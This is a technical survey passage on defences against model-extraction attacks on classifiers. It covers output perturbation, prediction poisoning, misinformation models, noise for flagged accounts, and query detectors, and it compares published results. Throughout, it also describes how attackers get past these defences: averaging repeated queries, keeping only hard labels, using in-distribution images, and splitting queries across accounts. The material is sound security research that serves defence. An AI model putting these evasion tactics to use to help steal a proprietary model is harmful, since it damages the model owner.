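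An attacker doing reconnaissance still needs the victim's answers, even for images they could label by hand, such as photographs of cats and dogs. Semi-supervised extraction reproduces some of the victim's mistakes. With 4,000 queries on CIFAR-10, Jagielski and colleagues' substitute had 93.29% accuracy and 93.99% fidelity. The victim was wrong on 4.25% of test images, so the substitute repeated between about 16% and 58% of the victim's mistakes. A network trained on hand-made labels would also share some of them, since certain images are hard for any classifier, but the attacker could not tell which ones without querying the victim.

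## How output-based defences work

The owner of a victim model can decide what its answers contain, but can't stop customers from saving them. An output-based defence withholds detail, adds noise or gives false answers so that a substitute model trained on them performs poorly. Honest customers may receive the altered answers too, so the defence must harm the attacker's training more than it harms ordinary use.

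Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, show that random noise can fail this test. They compare how often users get the victim's real answer with how often the substitute agrees with the victim. Suppose a two-class service answers by coin toss in a region containing 10% of all inputs. Half of these answers are wrong, so users get the real answer 95% of the time. The attacker learns nothing about the region. Under the paper's assumptions, the attacker has to guess between a model that matches the victim there and one that gives the opposite class throughout, so the substitute's expected agreement also falls to 95%.

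To do better, the owner has to exploit a difference between attackers and users. Many users read only the top class, while an attacker may train on all the probabilities. An attacker may also send more unusual inputs than users do, or use an account that looks suspicious. Each defence below relies on one or more of these differences. *Model Privacy* (2025) extends the theory to four learning algorithms, including neural networks, and to owners who don't know the attacker's method.

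To see what the defences do to an answer, suppose a victim with four classes rates a photograph 0.58 cat, 0.27 dog, 0.14 frog and 0.01 truck. If $y$ is this list and $y'$ is the altered one, a common measure of the damage is the L1 distance,

$$\lVert y-y'\rVert_1=\sum_{k}|y_k-y'_k|$$

which is 0 for an unaltered answer and at most 2.

### Defences that keep the top class

The simplest defences remove detail. Rounding to one decimal place turns the example into 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0, an L1 distance of 0.10. A top-two list gives cat and dog with their scores and omits the other classes. A hard label gives only "cat", equivalent to 1, 0, 0 and 0, an L1 distance of 0.84. These defences don't affect customers who want only the class, but customers who use the probabilities, for example to send doubtful cases to a person, lose some or all of the information they need.

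An attacker can always keep only the top class from a fuller answer, so results with hard labels show roughly the most that these defences can achieve. *Prediction Poisoning* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) measured this limit using Knockoff Nets with 50,000 queries. Hard labels lowered the substitute's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 23.4 points on a dataset of 200 bird species. Atli and colleagues found a much larger loss on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the effect there depends heavily on the set-up.

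As in the earlier comparisons of soft and hard labels, withholding probabilities helps mainly against attackers who have to use photographs from other sources, and it helps most reliably when the victim model has many classes.

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, return a full list of probabilities but make it misleading. Their defence, also known as reverse sigmoid, computes

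$$y'_k = c\Big[\,y_k-\beta\Big(s\big(\gamma\,s^{-1}(y_k)\big)-\tfrac12\Big)\Big], \qquad s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $s^{-1}$ is the inverse of $s$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the size and shape of the distortion, and $c$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the example becomes 0.317 cat, 0.230 dog, 0.207 frog and 0.246 truck. Cat still comes first, but truck, which the victim had almost ruled out, is now second.

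An attacker who knows the formula can't simply reverse it, because different probabilities can produce the same result. With these settings, probabilities of 0.02 and 0.27 give almost equal results before rescaling. If every class has two possible original values, an answer with $K$ classes has up to $2^K$ possible originals.

The formula doesn't always keep the same class on top. With the same settings, a class with a probability of 0.001 would overtake one at 0.40. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the defended CIFAR-10 victim gave the same top class as the original on only 85% of images. Its accuracy fell only from 75% to 73%, so most of the changes were probably on images that were hard for the victim to classify.

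To test the defence against attackers with good data, Lee and colleagues withheld a third of the training images from each image classifier and gave the attacker some of these without labels. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut the substitute's agreement with the victim from 82% to 40% after 19,200 queries. An attacker who trained on the altered probabilities with a different loss reached 18%, and one who trained a network to undo the distortion reached 22%. But an attacker who kept only the top class reached 78%.

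The defence mainly makes this last attacker send more queries. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with unaltered probabilities needed 4,800 queries to reach 78%, a quarter as many. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, an attacker did slightly better with probabilities for 300 images than with hard labels for 19,200. Lee and colleagues' claim that attackers need up to 64 times as many queries comes from this MNIST result. The increase matters only if the attacker has few suitable images or can't afford the extra queries.

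*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents two defences that keep the top class and limit the L1 distance to a budget $\varepsilon$. ModelGuard-W moves probability to the victim's least likely classes. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ it can move 0.25, so the example becomes 0.33 cat, 0.27 dog, 0.14 frog and 0.26 truck. This works well if the attacker trains on the returned probabilities unchanged, but an attacker who knows the method can try to reverse it.

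ModelGuard-S makes reversal harder by giving many different images the same answer. For each top class, it keeps an ordered list of earlier answers. For a new query, it returns the first answer on the list that lies within $\varepsilon$ of the real one. If there is none, it returns the real answer and adds it to the end of the list. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 and the first answer on the list for cat is 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02. The example's real answer is 0.26 away, so the customer receives the listed answer. A photograph rated 0.80, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05 is also 0.26 away and gets the same answer, so an attacker can't tell the two apart. Because the defence returns the first match, sending an image again always produces the same answer, which would not be true if it chose the closest entry each time.

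Tang and colleagues justify this design with a result from information theory. If $Y$ holds the real answers to $N$ queries, $Y'$ the altered ones and $\tilde Y$ the attacker's best reconstruction, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde Y-Y\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{NK}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2}{NK}\,h(Y\mid Y')\Big)$$

where $h(Y\mid Y')$ measures how uncertain the real answers remain once the attacker has seen the altered ones. More uncertainty means a larger unavoidable error, whatever method the attacker uses. The bound makes no assumption about the attacker's images, but it covers only the recovery of probabilities. An attacker whose images are good enough to learn from the top class alone has no need to recover them.

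### Poisoning the substitute's training

Prediction poisoning takes advantage of the fact that attackers train on the answers and ordinary users don't. Orekondy and colleagues look for an altered answer that pushes the substitute's weights in the wrong direction. Let $G$ be the table of derivatives of the substitute's log-probabilities with respect to its weights. Training on the real answer moves the weights in the direction $G^\top y$, and the defence tries to turn this direction as far as possible:

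$$\max_{y'}\;\left\lVert\frac{G^\top y'}{\lVert G^\top y'\rVert}-\frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert}\right\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert y-y'\rVert_1\le\varepsilon$$

The owner can't see the substitute's weights, so the defence calculates $G$ on a stand-in network. Orekondy and colleagues got their best results from a stand-in with random, untrained weights. The defence then tries putting all the probability on each class in turn and selects the answer $y^*$ that turns the direction most. Finally, it mixes this with the real answer:

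$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,y+\alpha\,y^*$$

where the budget $\varepsilon$ determines $\alpha$. Mazeika and colleagues later replaced this trial-and-error search with a provably optimal method, which they call gradient redirection.

Suppose the worst class for the example is truck. With $\alpha=0.25$, the answer becomes about 0.44 cat, 0.20 dog, 0.11 frog and 0.26 truck. With $\alpha=0.5$, it becomes about 0.29 cat, 0.14 dog, 0.07 frog and 0.51 truck, so a user sees "truck".

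Poisoning an answer changes the direction in which training pushes the substitute's raw scores. If the substitute currently gives every class 0.25, the real answer pushes the four scores by 0.33, 0.02, −0.11 and −0.24. The milder poison turns that direction by about 43 degrees, so training still makes progress, but less efficiently. The stronger poison turns it by about 102 degrees, and any turn of more than 90 degrees pushes the scores away from the real answer.

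In practice the turn is usually smaller. Orekondy and colleagues measured it on a CIFAR-10 victim, giving the defence access to the substitute's actual weights. At settings that kept users' accuracy within ten points of normal, the average turn was about 25 degrees. It exceeded 90 degrees only at maximum distortion, which would make the service useless. At usable settings, the defence therefore slows the substitute's learning instead of reversing it.

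The defence still made the substitutes considerably less accurate. With 50,000 Knockoff Nets queries to the bird classifier, it reduced the substitute's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9% and users' accuracy by two points. On MNIST, it reduced the substitute's accuracy from 99.1% to 69.8% and users' accuracy by less than one point. Adding enough random noise to bring the MNIST substitute below 70% reduced users' accuracy to 56.4%.

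Orekondy and colleagues also tested a version of the defence that never changes the top class. An attacker who used only hard labels avoided its effect completely. Against the full version, an attacker using only hard labels got a CIFAR-10 substitute nine points less accurate than without a defence, because some of the labels were wrong.

The defence treats every query alike, so in principle it doesn't need the attacker to send unusual images. But Orekondy and colleagues tested it only on attackers who used images from other sources or altered copies of a few seed images. The reported benefit was therefore measured only against attackers who lack a large in-distribution set.

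### False answers to unfamiliar queries

Kariyappa and Qureshi designed Adaptive Misinformation so that the defence would not have to alter every user's answers. It relies on the victim model being less confident about unfamiliar images. If the victim's highest probability for an image is above a threshold $\tau$, the user gets the real answer. If it is below $\tau$, the user gets an answer from a second network, the *misinformation model*.

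The owner trains the victim on its normal data and also on a collection of unrelated images, for which it learns to spread its probability evenly over the classes. This makes foreign queries easier to recognise. The misinformation model learns from the normal data, but with a loss that rewards mistakes. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, the loss is $-\log(1-m(x)_y)$, where $m(x)_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. The loss is lowest when this probability is zero. The service combines the two networks as follows:

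$$y'=(1-\alpha)\,f(x)+\alpha\,m(x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{\nu(\max_k f(x)_k-\tau)}}$$

Kariyappa and Qureshi set $\nu$ to 1,000, which makes the change very abrupt. An image whose top probability is 0.005 above the threshold gets an answer that is more than 99% real.

In the example, the top probability is 0.58. With $\tau=0.5$, the customer gets the real answer. With $\tau=0.7$, the customer gets only the misinformation model's answer, perhaps 0.05 cat, 0.10 dog, 0.25 frog and 0.60 truck. The honest users harmed by this are mostly those with difficult images. Someone who submits a blurry photograph of a cat, for example, gets a confident wrong answer with no warning.

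Raising the threshold catches more foreign queries but also misleads more users. (Kariyappa and Qureshi write the opposite at one point, but their formula shows this relationship.) *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) reports that a CIFAR-10 victim's accuracy fell from 91.56% without the defence to 91.23%, 89.10% and 85.14% at three rising thresholds.

Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defence on four victims, which classified handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 images and 17 kinds of flower. They used only two attacks:

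- Knockoff Nets, with 50,000 surrogate images from other collections. The attacker queried the CIFAR-10 victim with CIFAR-100 images and the flower classifier with ImageNet.
- Jacobian-based augmentation, which started from 150 seeds and altered them over six rounds.

The attackers used the same architecture as the victim. For CIFAR-10 and the flowers, they started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

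The most striking result came from the flower classifier, Flowers-17. The Knockoff Nets substitute reached 14.3% accuracy against this defence, compared with 63.6% against prediction poisoning. Guessing would give about 6%. Users got about 91% accuracy under either defence, about seven points below the undefended victim's 98.2%. The paper's claim that the defence lowers users' accuracy by less than half a point refers to milder settings, which reduced substitutes' accuracy by up to 40%.

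Kariyappa and Qureshi attribute the difference between the two defences to how much of the real answer each one leaves in its output. Even the stronger poisoned answer above ranks cat over dog and dog over frog. In their tests on digits and flowers, substitutes were still around 50% accurate when prediction poisoning was strong enough to reduce users' accuracy to zero. An answer from the misinformation model doesn't contain the real probabilities, so the attacker learns less from it.

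An attacker might try to keep only the confident answers, assuming that these are real. Kariyappa and Qureshi respond that the owner can adjust the two networks to look equally confident. They also argue that few foreign queries would get real answers, so the attacker would need many more queries.

The tests cover only attackers with limited data. An attacker with many in-distribution images would mostly get the victim model's real predictions, because the model is usually confident about such images.

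The tests may also understate how much the defence reduces users' accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi measured that accuracy on test images from the same collection as the training data. They trained the CIFAR-10 victim to give low-confidence predictions on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of cats, dogs and trucks. A customer whose photographs resemble ImageNet's more than CIFAR-10's could therefore get false answers about ordinary pictures of cats, dogs or trucks.

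### Noise for suspected accounts

Other defences use information from more than one query. *QUEEN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) bases its response on how much of each class a series of queries has covered. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a separate detector has already flagged some accounts as suspicious, and adds noise only to the answers those accounts receive.

Caliber adds normally distributed noise, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, to each raw score before the network converts the scores into probabilities. In the example, if the noise is −0.6 for cat, 0.7 for dog, 0.1 for frog and −0.2 for truck, the answer becomes 0.31 cat, 0.53 dog, 0.15 frog and 0.01 truck, and the top class changes from cat to dog. With $\sigma=1$, dog overtakes cat about 29% of the time. The noise changes the top class less often when the victim is more certain.

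The same amount of noise can ruin one model and hardly affect another, because models produce raw scores on different scales. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the gap between the two highest scores on a set of test images, take the median gap $S$, and define the strength of the noise as $v=\sigma^2/S^2$. They found that accuracy then falls along a similar curve for many models:

$$\tilde A(v)=b+\frac{1-b}{1+(v/v_{50})^p}$$

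Here $\tilde A$ is accuracy on a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for the unaltered model, and $b$, $v_{50}$ and $p$ are numbers the owner fits to the model. The owner chooses the accuracy that flagged accounts should get and calculates the noise needed to produce it. Across 25 combinations of image models and datasets, the measured accuracy differed from the target by 1.1% on average.

An attacker can try to remove the noise by sending each image $M$ times and averaging the answers, which reduces the variance from $\sigma^2$ to $\sigma^2/M$. Wang and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error, so reducing the noise from strength $v$ to $v_{\text{use}}$ takes at least $v/v_{\text{use}}$ queries per image. They say this bound applies to recovering the scores for one image. It doesn't limit how well an attacker can train a substitute on many images.

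In their extraction tests, they trained a victim on half of CIFAR-100's training images and gave the attacker the other half without labels, so the attacker had in-distribution data. The table shows substitutes trained on one noisy answer per image, when the flagged account receives answers at three levels of accuracy.

| Model | No noise | Account keeps 95% of accuracy | 85% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
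| Victim, as the flagged account sees it | 64.0% | 60.7% | 54.3% | 47.2% |
| Substitute, ResNet-56 | 59.7% | 57.8% | 54.2% | 49.3% |
| Substitute, ResNet-110 (same as victim) | 61.0% | 59.5% | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| Substitute, VGG-16 | 60.1% | 60.2% | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The mildest setting made little difference to the attacker. At the strongest setting, the substitutes lost 9 to 11 points of accuracy, and the answers given to the flagged account lost almost 17. All three substitutes were more accurate than the answers they learned from, probably because errors on different images partly cancelled out during training. The defence therefore harms a customer flagged by mistake more than it harms an attacker.

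Averaging the answers to repeated queries removed most of the noise's remaining effect. In a separate run at the strongest setting, the substitute scored 50.0% with one query per image, 56.9% with four and 60.4% with sixteen. Without noise it would have scored 60.5%. At a tenth of a cent per query, sixteen queries for each of 25,000 images would cost $400, compared with $25 for one query per image.

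The owner can stop this by making the noise depend on the image, so that repeating a query always returns the same answer. The substitute then scored 50.3% even with sixteen queries per image. Wang and colleagues concede that an attacker could send slightly altered copies instead, each of which would get new noise.

Caliber doesn't require the attacker's images to look unusual, but the detector might require it. Wang and colleagues note that existing detectors flag queries that differ from normal use, and that extraction and heavy legitimate use can overlap. Their tests start after the detector has flagged the attacker, so they don't measure how often the detector would flag an attacker who sends ordinary images.

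### Comparing the defences

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the victims, the attacks and the harm to users all differ. Tang and colleagues tested seven defences under the same conditions. Their attackers sent 50,000 ImageNet photographs to a classifier of 200 bird species with 82.2% accuracy, and 50,000 Tiny-ImageNet images to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.7% accuracy. The researchers let prediction poisoning, reverse sigmoid and ModelGuard change the outputs by an L1 distance of at most about 1, without changing the top class. Adaptive Misinformation lowered accuracy for users by 1.0 percentage point on birds and 1.3 on CIFAR-10.

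The attackers knew which defence they faced. They trained on the answers as they arrived, and also tried using only hard labels, adding the rotation loss, averaging the answers for several altered copies of an image, and training a network to undo the defence. Tang and colleagues also created a stronger attack using a lookup table, which lists possible real answers and what the defence would turn each one into. The attacker averages the real answers whose defended versions match the answer they received.

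A full table would be too large to build, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs only with answers close to the true one for each query. A real attacker doesn't know the true answers, so results from this attack, and from a variant that trains a network on the table, are a worst case for the owner. The results table below lists them separately.

| Defence | Birds, answers used as given | Birds, best attack without lookup table | Birds, best of all attacks | CIFAR-10, best attack without lookup table | CIFAR-10, best of all attacks |
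|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Hard labels | 49.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Reverse sigmoid | 57.7% | 61.4% | 71.4% | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 60.9% | 71.2% | 84.8% | 87.2% |
| Adaptive Misinformation | 52.1% | 52.1% | 71.6% | 84.8% | 87.1% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 67.7% | 83.5% | 85.6% |
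| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 53.0% | 55.6% | 85.4% | 85.4% |

Tang and colleagues recommend ModelGuard-S because it stays effective against every attack. That advantage comes mainly from attacks that use the lookup table. Without those attacks, ModelGuard-W protected both victims best, and ModelGuard-S did about as well as plain hard labels on birds.

The ModelGuard-W results also show the limit of defences that leave the top class unchanged. An attacker who trained on its answers as given reached only 32.1% on birds, but one who kept only the top class reached 49.1%. No defence that keeps the top class can push a well-informed attacker below 49.1% there. On CIFAR-10, the attacker who kept only the top class reached 83.5%, within five points of the result with no defence. Tang and colleagues conclude that no such defence can do much for a victim with so few classes.

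Adaptive Misinformation looks much weaker here than in Kariyappa and Qureshi's flower experiment. The two experiments used different victim models, but the defence also reduced accuracy for users by different amounts, one point on birds and seven on flowers. With the one-point loss, which most services might accept, it protected the bird classifier about as well as hard labels did.

Hard labels make every answer look equally certain, which is a drawback for customers who need to know when the model is unsure. Tang and colleagues tested whether users could recognise unfamiliar images from the victim's confidence. With hard labels, users could do no better than guess. With ModelGuard-S and an L1 budget of up to 0.75, a familiar image still received a higher confidence score than an unfamiliar one at least 80% of the time.

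## Why defences weaken when an attacker's queries look like normal use

Most of the attackers in those tests queried the victim with photographs from other collections. An attacker who holds in-distribution images doesn't have to do that, which creates a problem for any defence that relies on unusual queries:

1. The service must give normal users the victim's real answer nearly all the time.
2. An attacker with in-distribution data can send the same kinds of query that normal users send.
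3. A defence that judges each query separately has only the query to go on, so it must treat the attacker's queries and the users' queries alike.
4. The attacker therefore gets the real answer about as often as normal users do.

Shafran and colleagues similarly argue that no defence can stop an attacker who samples only from the victim's domain without also worsening the answers users get in that domain.

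The arithmetic is simple. Let $P$ be the distribution of normal users' queries, $f(x)$ the victim's top class for query $x$, and $D(x)$ the class that the defended service returns. The share of normal queries that get a false answer is

$$\delta=\Pr_{x\sim P}\big[D(x)\neq f(x)\big]$$

and an attacker who draws $n$ queries from the same distribution should expect $n\delta$ false labels. If $\delta$ is 0.5%, about 20 of 4,000 labels are false, or one or two of 250. Genç's CIFAR-10 victim, with 94.4% accuracy, would mislabel about 224 of 4,000 new images with no defence at all. Another 20 wrong labels would make little difference.

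The attacker's images don't have to match the users' images exactly. Suppose the attacker draws queries from a distribution $Q$ with $Q(x)\le\rho P(x)$ for every input, so no input is more than $\rho$ times as common among the attacker's queries as among the users'. Then at most a fraction $\rho\delta$ of the answers the attacker receives are false. With $\rho=3$, that is 1.5%, or 60 of 4,000. An attacker with CIFAR-100 images sends pictures of mushrooms and clocks, which users of an animal and vehicle classifier almost never send. This makes $\rho$ so large that the limit is useless, and the owner can falsify nearly all of the attacker's answers while giving users few false ones.

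The owner could give everyone more false answers. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defence as a procedure that returns a false label with some probability. It proves that one extraction strategy then needs only a logarithmic factor more queries. Repeating queries removes random errors with little extra effort, as it did with Caliber's noise. If a two-class service gives a false answer a tenth of the time, independently for each query, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. The owner can prevent this by always giving the same answer for the same image, but then users can't get the right answer by asking again either.

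### False answers outside the victim's domain

Shafran and colleagues tested how much attackers depend on honest answers to out-of-distribution queries. They started with a toy classifier whose two classes meet along the line $y=\alpha x$. Users care only about inputs with $x$ between 20 and 80. An attacker can find the line with as few as two points, taken from anywhere. If the owner adds a different line on each side of the users' region, an attacker who doesn't know where that region is needs at least six points to learn the whole boundary. With two added lines on each side, the minimum is ten. An attacker who knows to query between 20 and 80 still needs only two points.

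They then built the same thing for real classifiers. The defence divides each class's training images into five groups and assigns each group a false class. When the victim's confidence in its top class is above a threshold, the service returns the real answer, as in Adaptive Misinformation. Below the threshold, it finds the group the query most resembles and draws its answer from a statistical model of the victim's usual raw scores for that group's false class, so a false answer looks much like a real one. Similar queries tend to get the same false class, which gives the substitute a consistent but useless pattern to learn.

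Shafran and colleagues gave attackers different shares of the victim's training inputs, plus a number of extra queries equal to the size of the training set. For the CIFAR-10 victim, the extra queries were random noise, CIFAR-100 images or images of house numbers. Another attacker used 20 million synthetic queries from DFME. The false answers did more harm to attackers who had less in-distribution data. These answers lowered the substitutes' accuracy towards the level attainable with the in-distribution images alone, and sometimes below it.

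An attacker with half of CIFAR-10's training images gained little from extra queries even when none of the answers were falsified, so falsifying them could remove little benefit. This attacker could also avoid any harm from false answers by not sending the extra queries.

However, the defence seriously affected normal users. At ordinary settings, the victim model was more than 90% confident about 59% of random noise images, so its confidence did not reliably identify foreign images. Shafran and colleagues therefore softened the probabilities with a temperature of 2 before applying the threshold. Almost no noise images then passed a 90% threshold, but many normal images failed it too.

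| Confidence threshold | Normal queries given false answers | Users' accuracy | Normal queries given false answers, softened | Users' accuracy, softened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.5% | 0% | 95.5% |
| 75% | 2.5% | 94.5% | 7.4% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 4.7% | 93.2% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| 95% | 6.5% | 92.0% | 40.5% | 60.4% |

The attack tests used the softened version, so users lost four points even at the mildest setting in the table. Shafran and colleagues present the system as a benchmark for attacks and say it should not count as a defence. Users would presumably lose less with a better detector.

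At the mildest softened setting, an attacker who sent 4,000 new in-distribution images would get about 296 false answers, far more than the 20 in the earlier example. But normal users would get false answers at the same rate. The attackers in these tests probably got false answers less often, because their in-distribution images came from the victim's own training set and the victim would have been confident about nearly all of them.

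The false answers had less effect on the sentence-pair classifier. The victim model gave confident predictions for sentences from Wikipedia and even for strings of real words in random order, probably because both share many common words with its training data. Only strings of random letters behaved like noise images. An attacker of a text model may therefore get unaltered answers using material that no user would send.

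### Steering the substitute's training

Gradient redirection, with which Mazeika and colleagues improved on prediction poisoning, also alters answers without looking for unusual queries. It uses the same table of derivatives, $G$. The owner picks a direction $z$ for the substitute's weights and looks for the altered answer $y'$ that pushes them furthest that way:

$$\max_{y'}\;(G^\top y')\cdot z\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert y-y'\rVert_1\le\varepsilon$$

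where $y'$ must still be a valid list of probabilities. Since $(G^\top y')\cdot z$ equals $y'\cdot(Gz)$, each class has a fixed value, its entry in $Gz$. The best answer moves $\varepsilon/2$ of the probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest.

In the earlier example of 0.58 cat, 0.27 dog, 0.14 frog and 0.01 truck, suppose the four classes have values of −0.2, 0.1, −0.5 and 0.4. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the owner can move 0.25 of the probability. The owner moves it all to truck, which has the highest value, taking 0.14 from frog, which has the lowest, and the other 0.11 from cat, which has the next lowest. The customer sees 0.47 cat, 0.27 dog, 0.00 frog and 0.26 truck.

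Prediction poisoning pushes against the real answer to each query, so its effects on different queries can cancel out. Mazeika and colleagues instead set every entry of $z$ to 1, which pushes all the weights the same way on every query. They calculated $G$ on a stand-in network trained briefly on the attacker's queries. This favours the defence, because a real owner wouldn't know which queries were the attacker's.

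They tested gradient redirection and Adaptive Misinformation against their knowledge-limited and distribution-aware attackers. The table shows how many percentage points each defence added to the substitute's error rate, compared with no defence, when users lost one point of accuracy.

| Victim | Adaptive Misinformation, knowledge-limited | Adaptive Misinformation, distribution-aware | Gradient redirection, knowledge-limited | Gradient redirection, distribution-aware |
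|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| 200 bird species | 23.4 | 13.5 | 16.6 | 13.8 |

Adaptive Misinformation did less harm to the distribution-aware attacker on all three victims, as the argument implies. The comparison is cleanest for the bird classifier. The distribution-aware attacker had 30,000 photographs from ImageNet's bird classes, and the knowledge-limited attacker had Caltech-256's roughly 30,600 photographs of everyday objects, so the number of images can't explain the ten-point difference. The defence still lowered the distribution-aware attacker's score by 13.5 points, perhaps because most of ImageNet's birds are not species the victim was trained to recognise.

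Gradient redirection worked equally well against both attackers on CIFAR-10, but on the other two victims it was less effective against the distribution-aware attacker. Because this defence doesn't try to detect anything, some of the weakening with better data must have a cause other than failed detection. Perhaps the substitute learns enough from a clear image of one of the victim's classes to make up for a distorted output.

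The CIFAR-10 result, in which users lost one point and the distribution-aware attacker lost 7.4, is also consistent with the argument, because "the real answer" in the first premise means only the top class. The owner can give users and the attacker the same altered probabilities and still do more damage to the attacker, who trains on all of them.

An attacker can respond to degraded probabilities by keeping only the top class. Mazeika and colleagues tested this against gradient redirection, but only with knowledge-limited attackers on the two CIFAR victims. Those attackers did worse in most settings than they had with the full probabilities, though they lost less accuracy as the defence became more aggressive. A distribution-aware attacker should need the probabilities less. In Shafran and colleagues' experiments, soft labels raised accuracy by about four points for attackers with little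 in-distribution data and by almost nothing for those with more. Degrading the probabilities is therefore an exception to the argument, but a small one for an attacker with plenty of in-distribution images, at least when there are few classes.

### Detecting foreign photographs

Atli and colleagues built a detector that could reject queries unlike a service's normal inputs before they reached the model. They froze the weights of a public network pretrained on ImageNet and trained a new last layer to separate the victim's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. They tested the detector on the victim's test images, which stood in for normal use, and on 10,000 other ImageNet photographs.

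The detector caught 99% of foreign queries to the eye-disease and traffic-sign classifiers, 96% to the CIFAR-10 classifier and 93% to the bird classifier. Results were the same for photographs from OpenImages, which the detector hadn't trained on. But for the classifier of Caltech's 256 kinds of object, it caught only 63% of foreign queries and wrongly flagged 44% of normal ones. ImageNet contains 42% of Caltech's classes by name, so many of the "foreign" photographs showed the same kinds of object as the normal ones.

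Even the detectors with good results would flag enough normal queries to annoy customers. The CIFAR-10 detector wrongly flagged 4% of normal images, eight times the 0.5% in the earlier example. If 1% of a service's queries came from attackers, the detector would raise 96 correct alarms and 396 false ones per 10,000 queries.

The CIFAR-10 result may also depend partly on image sharpness. Atli and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10's tiny images, which made them blurry, and the detector could have learned to distinguish them from sharp ImageNet photographs. If so, an attacker could avoid detection by shrinking ImageNet photographs and enlarging them again, and the detector would wrongly flag a customer's sharp photograph of a dog.

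Atli and colleagues argue, without testing it, that in-distribution queries defeat every detector of this kind. They write that the share of normal queries the detector recognises would "clearly drop to 50%". That figure is doubtful, because a detector already in use would still pass 96% of normal CIFAR-10 queries. It would also pass 96% of the attacker's queries, since these would be the same kind of image. The Caltech result supports the general point, because the detector performed close to chance when the attacker's photographs overlapped with the victim's domain.

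### Normal users with unusual pictures

Real customers photograph things with different cameras, in different light and against different backgrounds, and some of their queries differ more from the victim model's training data than an attacker's do.

*D-ADD* measures how well a detector based on the victim's confidence separates an attacker's queries from normal ones. The attacker sends CIFAR-100 images to a CIFAR-10 victim, and the owner sets the threshold so that 95% of normal queries pass. When the normal queries are CIFAR-10 test images, 34% of the attacker's queries also pass. This rises to 58% when the normal queries are from STL-10, which shares nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes but has photographs from another source.

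The argument applies more widely when users are varied. An owner who wants to serve the STL-10 customers has to answer honestly over a larger range of inputs, all of which an attacker can use. The attacker would no longer need images from the victim's own source, because any reasonably clear pictures of the right classes would do. The owner has more freedom to alter answers for pictures that have no right answer, such as a teapot sent to a bird classifier. A Knockoff Nets attacker relies on those answers, but no user needs to know which bird a teapot most resembles.

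### Watching whole accounts

Because customers log in, the owner of a service can examine all the queries from an account together. One picture of a bus doesn't prove that a customer is an attacker, but a bus followed by a mushroom, a clock and a lobster is suspicious if the service classifies animals and vehicles.

D-ADD, the defence in the paper of that name, keeps a short window of each account's latest queries, 16 or 32 in the main tests. It doesn't store the images, only the lists of numbers, or features, that the victim's inner layers compute from them. It sorts these by predicted class and compares them with the training data:

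$$s=\sum_{c}\frac{n_c}{N}\Big(\lVert\mu_c-\mu_c^a\rVert^2+\mathrm{tr}\big[\Sigma_c+\Sigma_c^a-2(\Sigma_c\Sigma_c^a)^{1/2}\big]\Big)$$

Here $N$ is the size of the window and $n_c$ is the number of queries in it that the victim assigned to class $c$. For that class, $\mu_c$ and $\Sigma_c$ are the mean and covariance of the training images' features, and $\mu_c^a$ and $\Sigma_c^a$ are those of the account's queries. The score $s$ is high when, for example, the account's queries labelled "truck" differ from the training images of trucks in their average features or in how those features vary. If $s$ exceeds a threshold, the defence returns random labels to the account.

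Judging queries in windows works much better than judging them one at a time. With a threshold that passed 95% of normal queries, a 16-query window let through 0.03% of the CIFAR-100 attacker's queries when normal users sent CIFAR-10 test images, and 5.7% when they sent STL-10 images. The defence cut the substitute's accuracy from 87.1% to 12.4%, close to random guessing, without reducing the victim's accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images.

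It can do this only if the attacker's queries differ from normal ones on average, which the paper states as an assumption. One experiment comes close to testing what happens when they don't. The attacker mixed 5,000 in-distribution CIFAR-10 images with a much larger number from CIFAR-100.

| Queries to the CIFAR-10 victim | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mixed, no defence | 89.4% |
| Mixed, with D-ADD | 27.5% |
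| The 5,000 in-distribution images alone | 70.5% |

D-ADD passes the paper's test because adding foreign queries made the attacker worse off. But the attacker could reach 70.5% by leaving them out. An account that sent only the remaining 5,000 images would look normal to the detector, so it would presumably get unaltered answers to nearly all of them. This attacker also used ordinary supervised training, which makes poorer use of a small number of labels than the semi-supervised attacks described earlier.

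An in-distribution attacker might still stand out by the number and variety of queries. A farm that uses an image classifier might send only pictures of horses and dogs, while an attacker wants to cover all ten classes. D-ADD is designed to tolerate accounts that use only a few classes, because many honest customers do. An attacker could exploit this by sending the animal pictures from one account and the vehicle pictures from another.

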